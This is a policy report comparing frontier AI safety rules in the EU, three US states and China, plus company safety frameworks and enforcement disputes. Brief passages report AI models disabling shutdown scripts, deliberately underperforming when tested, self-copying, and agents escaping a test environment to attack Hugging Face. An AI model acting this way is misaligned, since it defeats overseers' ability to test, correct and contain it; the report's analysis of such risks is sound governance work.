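| Yearly outside audit of compliance | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Withholding a model whose risk is too high | Only if the Commission orders it | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

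The Act and the Code need separate columns because the safety framework comes from the voluntary Code. The Act requires model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, but it does not strictly require a framework, as the LessWrong post *Simple summary of AI safety laws* points out.

Publication is the weakest of the four shared requirements. A company that signs the Code sends its framework to the AI Office, but has to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risk. The state laws require companies to publish the whole framework on their websites, except for redactions, which they must explain.

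CSIS is wrong on two details that matter to anyone using it as a checklist. Illinois requires most incident reports within 72 hours, not 15 days, and SB 53 has applied since January 2026, not January 2027.

### Which models and which harms the rules cover

The regimes agree far less about which models these duties cover. The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the states' 10^26, and the states' total includes compute used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two thresholds.

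CSIS infers that the state laws would cover only two developers, xAI and OpenAI, which is probably too few. Epoch AI has to estimate training compute from outside the companies, and the laws also cover a company that has only begun to train a model above the compute threshold. METR lists Google and Anthropic among the developers the laws cover.

The states' $500 million revenue test counts the previous calendar year's revenue, including that of a company's affiliates. Frontier developers below that line still have some duties, although CSIS suggests otherwise. They must publish a short report on each new model, with facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no revenue test.

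The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of parameters and the quality or size of its training data (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex XIII*). A company whose model reaches the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue in the notification that the model does not pose systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 52*).

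California considered a weaker version of this power. Under an earlier text of SB 53, the attorney general could have reported to the legislature that smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk, but bringing them under the law would have taken a new statute. The final text drops that provision and relies on a yearly review of its definitions. New York gave its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* (2025) notes that the department can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could add to developers' obligations without another vote in the legislature.

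The lists of dangers only partly overlap. The Code names four risks that a developer must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The state laws do not cover manipulation. If a model could sway millions of voters with tailored falsehoods, its developer would have to assess that risk under the Code but not under California's catastrophic-risk rules.

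Even the definitions of cyber risk differ. The state definition covers a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a bank, state law would probably not have required the developer to plan for it, however large the losses. The Code's cyber offence category has no such condition.

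The state laws also set a much higher threshold for severity than the EU does. A single incident must cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and harm from information already publicly available in a similar form does not count. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, a violation of fundamental rights, and serious damage to the environment.

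CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law. But the state laws go further on models that a company uses internally. They require a large developer to manage the risks of that use and to send the state a summary of its assessments every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

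### A model on one side of the line

Suppose a company with $300 million in yearly revenue trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it in Paris and New York in early 2027. The training compute is four times the EU's threshold, so the company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. If the company has signed the Code, it must also write a safety framework and a model report, and examine whether the model could manipulate people on a large scale.

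California, New York and Illinois require none of this, because 4 × 10^25 is below their 10^26 threshold. Even with revenue of $5 billion a year, the company would be outside their frontier laws unless it had trained, or started training, another model above that threshold.

Now suppose the company improves the model with reinforcement learning that uses another 7 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. It becomes a frontier developer in the three states as soon as it starts that training with the intention of crossing the threshold. It must publish the short report when it releases the new version, and report critical safety incidents. State law still doesn't require it to have a safety framework, but it will need one in 2028 if its revenue reaches $600 million in 2027.

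A company that the state laws don't bind has the most to gain from knowing whether the regimes will keep agreeing, because it can still choose its safety practices. OpenAI and Google don't have that choice, since the state laws already bind them.

### From agreement to advice

The argument for acting on the agreement has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The regimes require the same practices.
2. They will go on requiring them.
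3. So a developer should adopt these practices now.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that adopting a practice early costs less or protects more than waiting.

The regimes require the same activities but mostly different documents. Under both the Code and the state laws, a developer has to decide which capabilities would be dangerous, check its models for them, and respond to what it finds. But the Code requires a framework to explain how the company decides whether a systemic risk is acceptable, while SB 53 requires a description of how the company "approaches" ten listed topics, and the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck thinks that the change of verb may make no practical difference, and notes that neither state law explicitly requires any particular test.

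A developer could therefore satisfy SB 53 with weak tests, provided that it described them honestly and ran them. The Code makes this harder because, in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". Security rules differ in the same way. The state laws hold a company to whatever practices its framework describes, while the Code sets a minimum that includes defending against criminals outside the company, insiders, and a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems.

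According to the law firm Freshfields' *Compliance in a Global AI Market* (2025), California's incident-reporting duties "mirror, but do not replicate" the EU's, and a company subject to both needs a compliance strategy that addresses the differences. The company in the example could use the same evaluations and evaluators for the EU and California, but it could not expect both to accept the same framework as complete.

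### Why the rules resemble one another

Nine bodies reached the same four requirements, but they did not work separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the requirements are sensible than it would be if they had. There are three competing explanations for their agreement.

The Brussels effect is the law professor Anu Bradford's term for the way EU rules spread beyond the EU. Global companies may find it easier to follow the EU's strict rules everywhere than to run separate systems, as they did with its data protection law, and other governments then adopt similar rules. There are traces of the same influence in AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill from February 2026, would treat a developer as having published the required protocol and report if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements.

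CSIS doubts that the EU was the main source for the state laws. The first influential document on governing frontier models was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The state laws still use its threshold of 10^26 operations, although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If the states had been copying the EU, they would more likely have chosen its threshold of 10^25.

Copying among the states explains much more of the agreement. All three statutes define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, and New York's preamble repeats California's finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". The version of New York's bill that passed in June 2025 had instead identified large developers by their spending on compute, used the term "critical harm", and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million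 for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) describes how the final version replaced much of this with California's language.

CSIS favours joint evolution as the explanation, meaning that the same people worked on several texts at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and, after the veto, chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the California report that led to SB 53. Many of the same civil society organisations, some with the same funders, lobbied on both sides of the Atlantic, and the same few companies responded. One of those companies, Anthropic, wrote one of the nine documents.

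Survey statisticians have a formula for how much such overlap matters. If n equally reliable judgments have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as this number of independent judgments:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judgments with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to about 3.5. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the correlation among AI laws.

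Common authorship considerably weakens the evidence that the four requirements reduce risk, because if Bengio, Bommasani and their colleagues share a mistake, all the texts may contain it. It matters less for whether lawmakers will keep the requirements, and may even make that more likely. The people who wrote these laws are likely to advise on the next ones, and legislators in a hurry prefer a text that has already passed elsewhere.

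### The least that industry would accept

The shared requirements may also be the ones that companies fought least. CSIS calls them the "minimum common denominator", and the record of SB 53 supports that description. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill's sponsors removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million "to address opposition concerns". The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost whistleblower protection, and assessments of internal use became confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

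New York's lawmakers dropped the ban on risky releases. The measures with the broadest legal support are therefore partly those that got through lobbying, and a measure's absence from the table is weak evidence of its value either way. For example, a proposed shutdown requirement failed in California for political reasons, which does not show that developers can do without a shutdown capability.

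Having a framework does not mean that a company manages its risks well. CSIS cites an assessment by SaferAI, which rated the risk management of every company with a published framework as weak or very weak and gave the best one 34 percent. In the 2025 AI Safety Index, only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for capabilities that could help with large-scale biological or cyber attacks. Both scorecards come from groups that want stricter rules, and they were published before most of the laws took effect, so the companies may have improved since.

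Enforcement may not expose the weak ones either. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that officials will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. Starting in 2028, Illinois's compliance audit will address part of this complaint.

This objection has a good reply, though the reply only helps predict which requirements will last. Few people will spend money to repeal a requirement that the largest companies can accept. Other legislatures have also added to the minimum in places when they adopted it. New York shortened California's deadline for incident reports and tripled the maximum fine for repeat violations, and Illinois added the audit. But New York left out California's whistleblower protection.

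### Will the regimes go on requiring them?

The best evidence that the rules will converge is how fast the template set by California's SB 53 has spread. CSIS suggests the law had a "lock-in effect", with the New York and Massachusetts bills moving quickly towards it once it reached its final, less controversial form. Illinois followed within a year. The June draft in Congress and the FRONTIER Act contain the same core duties.

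Law firms already advise clients as if the template were national. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", since developers will operate their models in those states and everywhere else. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are.

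Companies also wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Several developers began publishing theirs in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In Seoul the next year, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, only twelve companies had published a framework, so at least eight of the twenty had not kept the promise. If the practice stayed voluntary, the largest developers would probably continue it and others would probably stop.

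The similarity between the three state laws helped the template to spread, but it could also make them vulnerable to the same challenges. One federal statute could displace all three. A court ruling against one might threaten the others, though not equally. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks that the RAISE Act has a better chance than SB 53 against a claim that a state is regulating interstate commerce, because it applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. The EU's rules would remain in force in either case. They are the most useful check on the state laws in the table because they come from a different legal system and a different political majority, even if some of the same experts helped to write them.

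The four shared requirements look fairly safe in three of the five futures. Separate regimes and a federal minimum would preserve them, and a federal-only rule on the July model would restate them. Government approval of releases would probably build on them, since officials would need a risk assessment to decide whether to approve a model. Deregulation would end the American duties, but a developer selling in Europe would still have to assess and reduce its risks there.

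This overlap gives the company with a 4 × 10^25 model good reason to build its evaluations now and to write down how it decides what to do with the results. The EU already requires most of that work, and the states will require some of it if the company keeps growing. The overlap doesn't justify refining a framework to fit California's ten topics two years before California requires one, or stopping at the four shared requirements because no regulator has yet asked for more.

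## What China requires, and how much of it overlaps

CSIS's comparison leaves out China, which would have fit badly because a developer's duties there depend on whether it offers a service to the public, not on training compute. A small company that offers a chatbot to the public must test it and file with the government, while a company that trains a very large model only for its own research has no duties under China's main regulation on generative AI.

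### From a trained model to a public launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it.

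Article 17 requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete an algorithm filing and a security assessment. The filing is the shorter task and comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Within ten working days of launch, the company tells the CAC what type of algorithm it uses and for what purpose, and submits a self-assessment.

The security assessment supports a second filing, for the generative service. AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with the process, describes two routes in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* A company files with the CAC if it developed, fine-tuned or deployed its own model. If its app calls an already filed model, the company only registers the app, mostly with the provincial office, and receives a launch number, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*.

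By 30 June 2026, companies had completed 988 filings and 598 registrations. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives 796 and 481 for the end of February, so the CAC accepted about 48 filings a month over the next four months. The procedure works much like a licence, so China is the closest existing example of the future in which governments approve releases.

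The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. It developed from a technical document that TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published in February 2024. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but according to its introduction it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that wants to launch has good reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

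CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation, gives the tests and pass marks:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | No more than 5 percent illegal or harmful content |
| Training data after filtering | 4,000 items by hand for each type of data, and 10 percent of the total by software | 96 percent acceptable by hand, 98 percent by software |
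| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5 percent |

The company tests the model's answers with questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which it updates monthly. The bank must cover 31 types of risk. Eight fall under "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

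The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so it cannot pass by refusing everything that sounds political.

The refusal test also catches failures that the 90 percent mark would miss. Suppose a company builds the smallest permitted question bank, with 50 questions each on subversion, national security and image, and separatism. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 150 and acceptable answers to the rest would score 92.5 percent and pass. But if 60 of the 500 questions in the smallest permitted refusal bank covered those three topics, a model that answered all 60 would refuse at most 88 percent and fail.

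CSET's translators doubt that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

Labelling is a separate duty. Measures in force since September 2025 require a visible label for the audience and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider.

Once the service is running, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires the provider to stop illegal content, retrain the model to correct the problem, and report to the authorities. The provider must also act against anyone who uses the service to break the law, keep the records and report them. Under Article 19, inspectors can ask the provider to explain its training data, its data-labelling rules and how its algorithms work. Penalties range from warnings to an order to suspend the service.

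China has a separate procedure for cybersecurity incidents. Under CAC measures in force since November 2025, an ordinary network operator must report a "relatively major" incident, the third of four levels of severity, to the provincial office within four hours. New York allows 72 hours for its reports. The Chinese rule covers harm to networks and data, so it would probably apply to a model that broke into an outside server, but it would not cover deception of testers that did no damage.

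### What changed in 2026

Most of the binding changes in 2026 concerned content and consumers. The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January with a general clause on AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, judged in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the clause creates no new binding duties for developers.

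New rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbot companions, had more effect. Five agencies published them in April. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026) reported that the largest developers had begun switching off AI characters before the rules took effect on 15 July. According to a University of Cologne blog, a provider needs a security assessment at launch, after a major technical change, and on reaching one million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. It must also send a reminder to anyone who uses the service for more than two hours without a break. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) adds that app stores must check that such a service complies before listing it.

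The authorities also punished more violations. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to labelling and sector-specific rules. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) lists the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI among those the CAC sanctioned over labels. Chambers reports that prosecutors brought a criminal case against the founder of the AI service Alien Chat over pornographic output. The American frontier laws, by contrast, rely on civil penalties.

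In September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on civil liability for deepfakes, voice cloning and false AI output (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*). China still has no general AI law. In May, one was on the legislature's agenda but had no public draft (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). Legal experts have written their own drafts, one of which protects whistleblowers, according to AI Safety in China.

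### Severe risks appear in texts that bind nobody

None of the Chinese rules described so far deals directly with the dangers that Western frontier laws prioritize, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping human control. Chinese institutions address these dangers in voluntary documents.

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Version 2.0, from 2025, introduced five levels of risk, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs counted more than 30 recommended measures over a system's life, such as logging and the ability to return to an earlier version. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the framework is not binding but may preview later standards, and that it addresses loss of control and the risks of openly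 released models.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced it on 14 September and goes much further on dangerous behaviour by models. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately underperformed when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It raises the possibility in its preface that AI will improve itself faster than people can predict or control, and calls in its principles for research towards shared guidelines on catastrophic risk.

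The framework is not legally binding on companies. In a state television interview, published by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng said regulators can still use it as a yardstick to judge a company. The tests to go with it are incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told state television that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

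In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the nearest Chinese equivalent of a Western safety framework. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that call for stronger safeguards, for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. No company has to adopt it, though the laboratory has used it to assess models. Concordia also runs a platform that tests leading models independently. In 2026, AI Safety in China announced the platform's main findings, first that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and then that risk scores had risen severalfold.

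Chinese companies have also made promises, which no authority enforces. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance in December 2024 to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks, protect data and be open about what their models can do. Zhipu AI had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

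Some companies are doing more than the law requires. The newsletter reported in autumn 2026 that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that the developer of Kimi had curbed the model's use for cyberattacks, and that ByteDance had created a safety department. But AI Safety in China reported that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

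### Practice by practice

| Practice | China | EU and US states | What a developer can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Binding, with fixed pass marks, mostly on content | Binding on severe risks, though the states let developers choose the tests | Testing software, trained graders, sampling methods |
| Records of training data | Source, licence and consent for the data used | The EU requires documentation and a summary; the state frontier laws do not | Nearly all of the records |
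| Labelling of generated content | Visible and hidden labels | The EU has transparency duties; the state frontier laws have none | The marking system, with a different format |
| Incident reports | Illegal content and cybersecurity incidents | Serious or critical safety incidents | Monitoring, logs, staff on call |
| New assessment after a major update | The company's own assessment | New or updated reports | The internal routine that triggers it |
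| Safety framework | Voluntary | Binding in the states above the thresholds, and on signatories of the EU's Code | Little |
| Political content controls | Binding | None | Nothing |

Training data records transfer best between countries because they document facts that don't depend on the regulator, such as when a company bought a dataset and under what contract. The Chinese standard requires companies to keep open-source licences, collection records, contracts for purchased data and proof of consent for personal information. These records contain most of what a European regulator would need to check a summary of training data.

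Both sides require testing before release, but the tests transfer only in part because the Chinese pass marks are averages. Categories outside the first 17 need only 20 questions each, or 1 percent of a 2,000-question bank, so a model could give a dangerous answer to every question in one of them and still score 99 percent. An average is a reasonable way to measure how often a chatbot insults people, but not whether it helps with a biological weapon, where one complete answer may be enough to cause the harm.

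Chinese and Western incident reporting both involve detecting and investigating problems, but the definitions of an incident differ so much that an event may be reportable in only one place. For example, a chatbot giving a banned political answer matters to the CAC but not to any Western authority.

### Duties that pull in different directions

Some requirements conflict outright. China's 90 percent mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a company cannot rely only on a filter for Chinese users and has to train the model itself to respect the political limits. A company with one model for the whole world would then apply those limits to its customers in Paris too. Fine-tuning a separate version for the mainland avoids this, but the company then has two models to test and maintain.

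The documents also have different readers. The US state laws rely on publication, while the Chinese system requires only some public notices, such as a service's limitations and the personal information it collects. Companies give the detailed evidence to officials, who must keep it confidential. A company can write both documents from the same facts, so handling this difference mostly takes extra time.

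Foreign investigations create a harder conflict. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The article leaves unclear whether the EU's AI Office counts as such a body when it demands a developer's documents, so a company that guesses wrongly could break one law while trying to obey the other. China also introduced new export controls on AI in October 2026. AI Safety in China judged that they would not end the open release of model weights, but developers still have to check them before moving models or technical files abroad.

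China's requirement that companies report lawbreaking users to the authorities would conflict with European privacy law if a company applied it to Europeans. The requirement covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, so keeping separate user databases largely avoids the conflict.

### One developer in two markets

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, has $3 billion in annual revenue and runs a chatbot that has completed filing in China. In mid-2027 it starts selling access in Paris and San Francisco. The model exceeds the compute thresholds of both the EU and California, and the company exceeds California's revenue threshold.

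A developer's Chinese file contains records of training data, rules for the people who label data, question banks with results, a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, user agreements and a procedure for updates. The data records can go almost directly into the EU's technical documentation. The test results on discrimination and privacy are useful for the Code of Practice, under which developers also look for risks to fundamental rights. The keyword list and most of the political questions apply only in China.

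The company then has to create a safety framework, evaluations for biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks, a security plan for its model weights, a public report for California and regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, none of which the Chinese file required. This is the larger and more expensive part of the work. Its engineers can run the new evaluations on the existing testing software, but the company will need different specialists to write the questions and judge the answers.

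The investment in Chinese question banks is the easiest to lose, because the company must refresh the banks monthly and a revised standard could change the 31 categories. The testing software, sampling procedures and data records would still be usable after such a revision, and they would keep some value if the company left the Chinese market.

### Convergence or surface likeness

Xiaotong Sun's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, from the University of Turku, finds that the EU, the US and China all sort AI uses by risk and rely on transparency, and that they agree most clearly on labelling. Framework 3.0 supports the view that China is also converging with the West on severe risks, since its examples of deceptive models resemble those in Western laboratories' reports. China's AI regulator also drew attention to loss of control and the combination of AI and biology in September 2026,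 according to AI Safety in China.

Sceptics point to the binding rules. Zou and Zhang, scholars of law and communication, find that the Interim Measures focus on the safety and security of information content. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, rates the safety and transparency of all Chinese frontier companies below xAI's, and suggests that a binding law at least as strong as SB 53 would show that China was serious. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely to arise soon. Sun also concedes that the transparency rules vary widely in scope and execution.

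The sceptics are right about current law, because a Chinese developer can meet every binding requirement described here without testing whether its model could help with a biological attack. The case for convergence is a forecast with one good precedent. TC260's technical document of February 2024 became a national standard that took effect 21 months later. If the parts of Framework 3.0 on loss of control became a standard at the same speed, it would take effect around June 2028. That date is weakly supported, because it rests on one precedent and content rules had far more political backing than loss of control has now. A company that builds severe-risk evaluations for Europe in 2027 would still have them ready if such a standard arrived.

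## Published safety frameworks that bind the companies that write them

Chinese law does not require companies to write safety frameworks for severe risks, and neither did Western law when the practice began. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

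The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 also promised to explain in their frameworks what level of risk they would find intolerable and how they would keep their models below that level. Nobody could penalise a company for breaking the promise. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks have five parts. Risk domains are the kinds of harm the company plans for, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Thresholds are the levels of model capability at which a domain becomes a serious concern. Safeguards are the protections the company says it will put in place for each threshold. Decision rights specify who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and who can overrule that judgment. Review dates are when the company commits to revisiting the document.

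Thresholds and safeguards work together as if-then rules. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend that a company start with its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept, and then choose one measurable sign of danger and one measurable sign that its safeguards work.

Suppose a company will accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. Its analysts estimate that a model able to solve 60 percent of a set of expert hacking problems would exceed this limit unless safeguards stopped 99 percent of malicious requests. The company could then commit to holding back any model that solves at least 50 percent of the problems unless the company can show that its safeguards stop 99 percent of malicious requests. The gap between 50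 and 60 percent is a safety margin, because a model's abilities can jump between tests.

OpenAI applied a less numerical rule in 2026. In August it found preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it paused work on the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. The company believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the rating required stronger safeguards. The threshold changed what the company did, although staff had to judge what counted as "many" or "well-protected".

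### What each law asks a company to write, and who reads it

| Part of the framework | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control | As in California | Those weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation, and other systemic risks the company identifies |
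| Thresholds and safeguards | Describe the company's approach | Describe in detail how the company handles them | Explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable |
| Decision rights | Describe internal governance | As in California, in detail | Explain who inside the company is responsible for what |
| Review | At least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | As in California | Update as appropriate |
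| Readers | The public, apart from redactions | The public, apart from redactions | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only where needed to manage risk |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the AI Act |

Illinois will require a framework like California's from January 2028.

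Anyone can compare a public framework with what the company did, so a rival, a journalist or a campaign group can raise the alarm about a breach. The AI Office can demand more detail than a company would publish, but outsiders can't check the company's conduct against a document they haven't seen. The company's own engineers may not have seen it either, because the Code encourages signatories to share the framework with staff but, as METR notes, doesn't require it. A company that could be fined for an engineer's shortcut has good reason to share it anyway.

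### How a promise became enforceable

SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks, so a developer that promises little and keeps its promises complies with the law, while the state can fine one that promises a great deal and keeps only most of its promises. Only the attorney general can sue, and the National Law Review notes that the law gives private citizens no right to do so.

Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises to monitor every test of a new model and fails to monitor 40 of them, a court could treat that as one violation, with a fine of up to $1 million, or as 40 violations, with fines of up to $40 million.

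In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation that a company had broken the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

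The dispute was over one passage of the framework, which OpenAI read as requiring the extra safeguards only for models with a certain kind of autonomy. Its tests had not found that autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Intelligibberish's blog post *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), OpenAI also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode objected that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release, rather than pleading ambiguity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires very little, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law.

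OpenAI's defence shows how an unclear sentence can protect the company that wrote it. The law gives outsiders a document to compare with the company's conduct, but they can conclude little from the comparison if the document can be read two ways.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but relied on older laws. In July, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that it broke its own internal policies.

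OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The older laws offer remedies that SB 53's penalty clause lacks. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists court orders to stop the practices, repayment of money and surrender of profits, as well as a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business conduct generally, so Bonta can use safety promises that OpenAI made outside its framework. A company that moves an ambitious promise from its framework to a blog post could therefore still be sued for breaking it.

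### The incentive to promise less

A company deciding whether to promise round-the-clock monitoring might estimate that it has a 10 percent chance of breaking the promise in a given year and that the state would discover half of such breaches. If each discovered breach brought one maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine would be 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $50,000 a year. These figures are invented, but any realistic expected fine would be tiny compared with the cost of the monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

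A $50,000 fine will rarely affect whether a company monitors its models, but it may discourage the company from promising to, because the company can avoid the fine by doing the same monitoring without the promise. Outsiders then can't check the monitoring, and managers have one less reason to keep it running when a release is late.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and puts commitments related to competitors in an appendix. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite to more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

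GovAI thought it better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. But GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Anthropic did add a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports with provisions for outside review.

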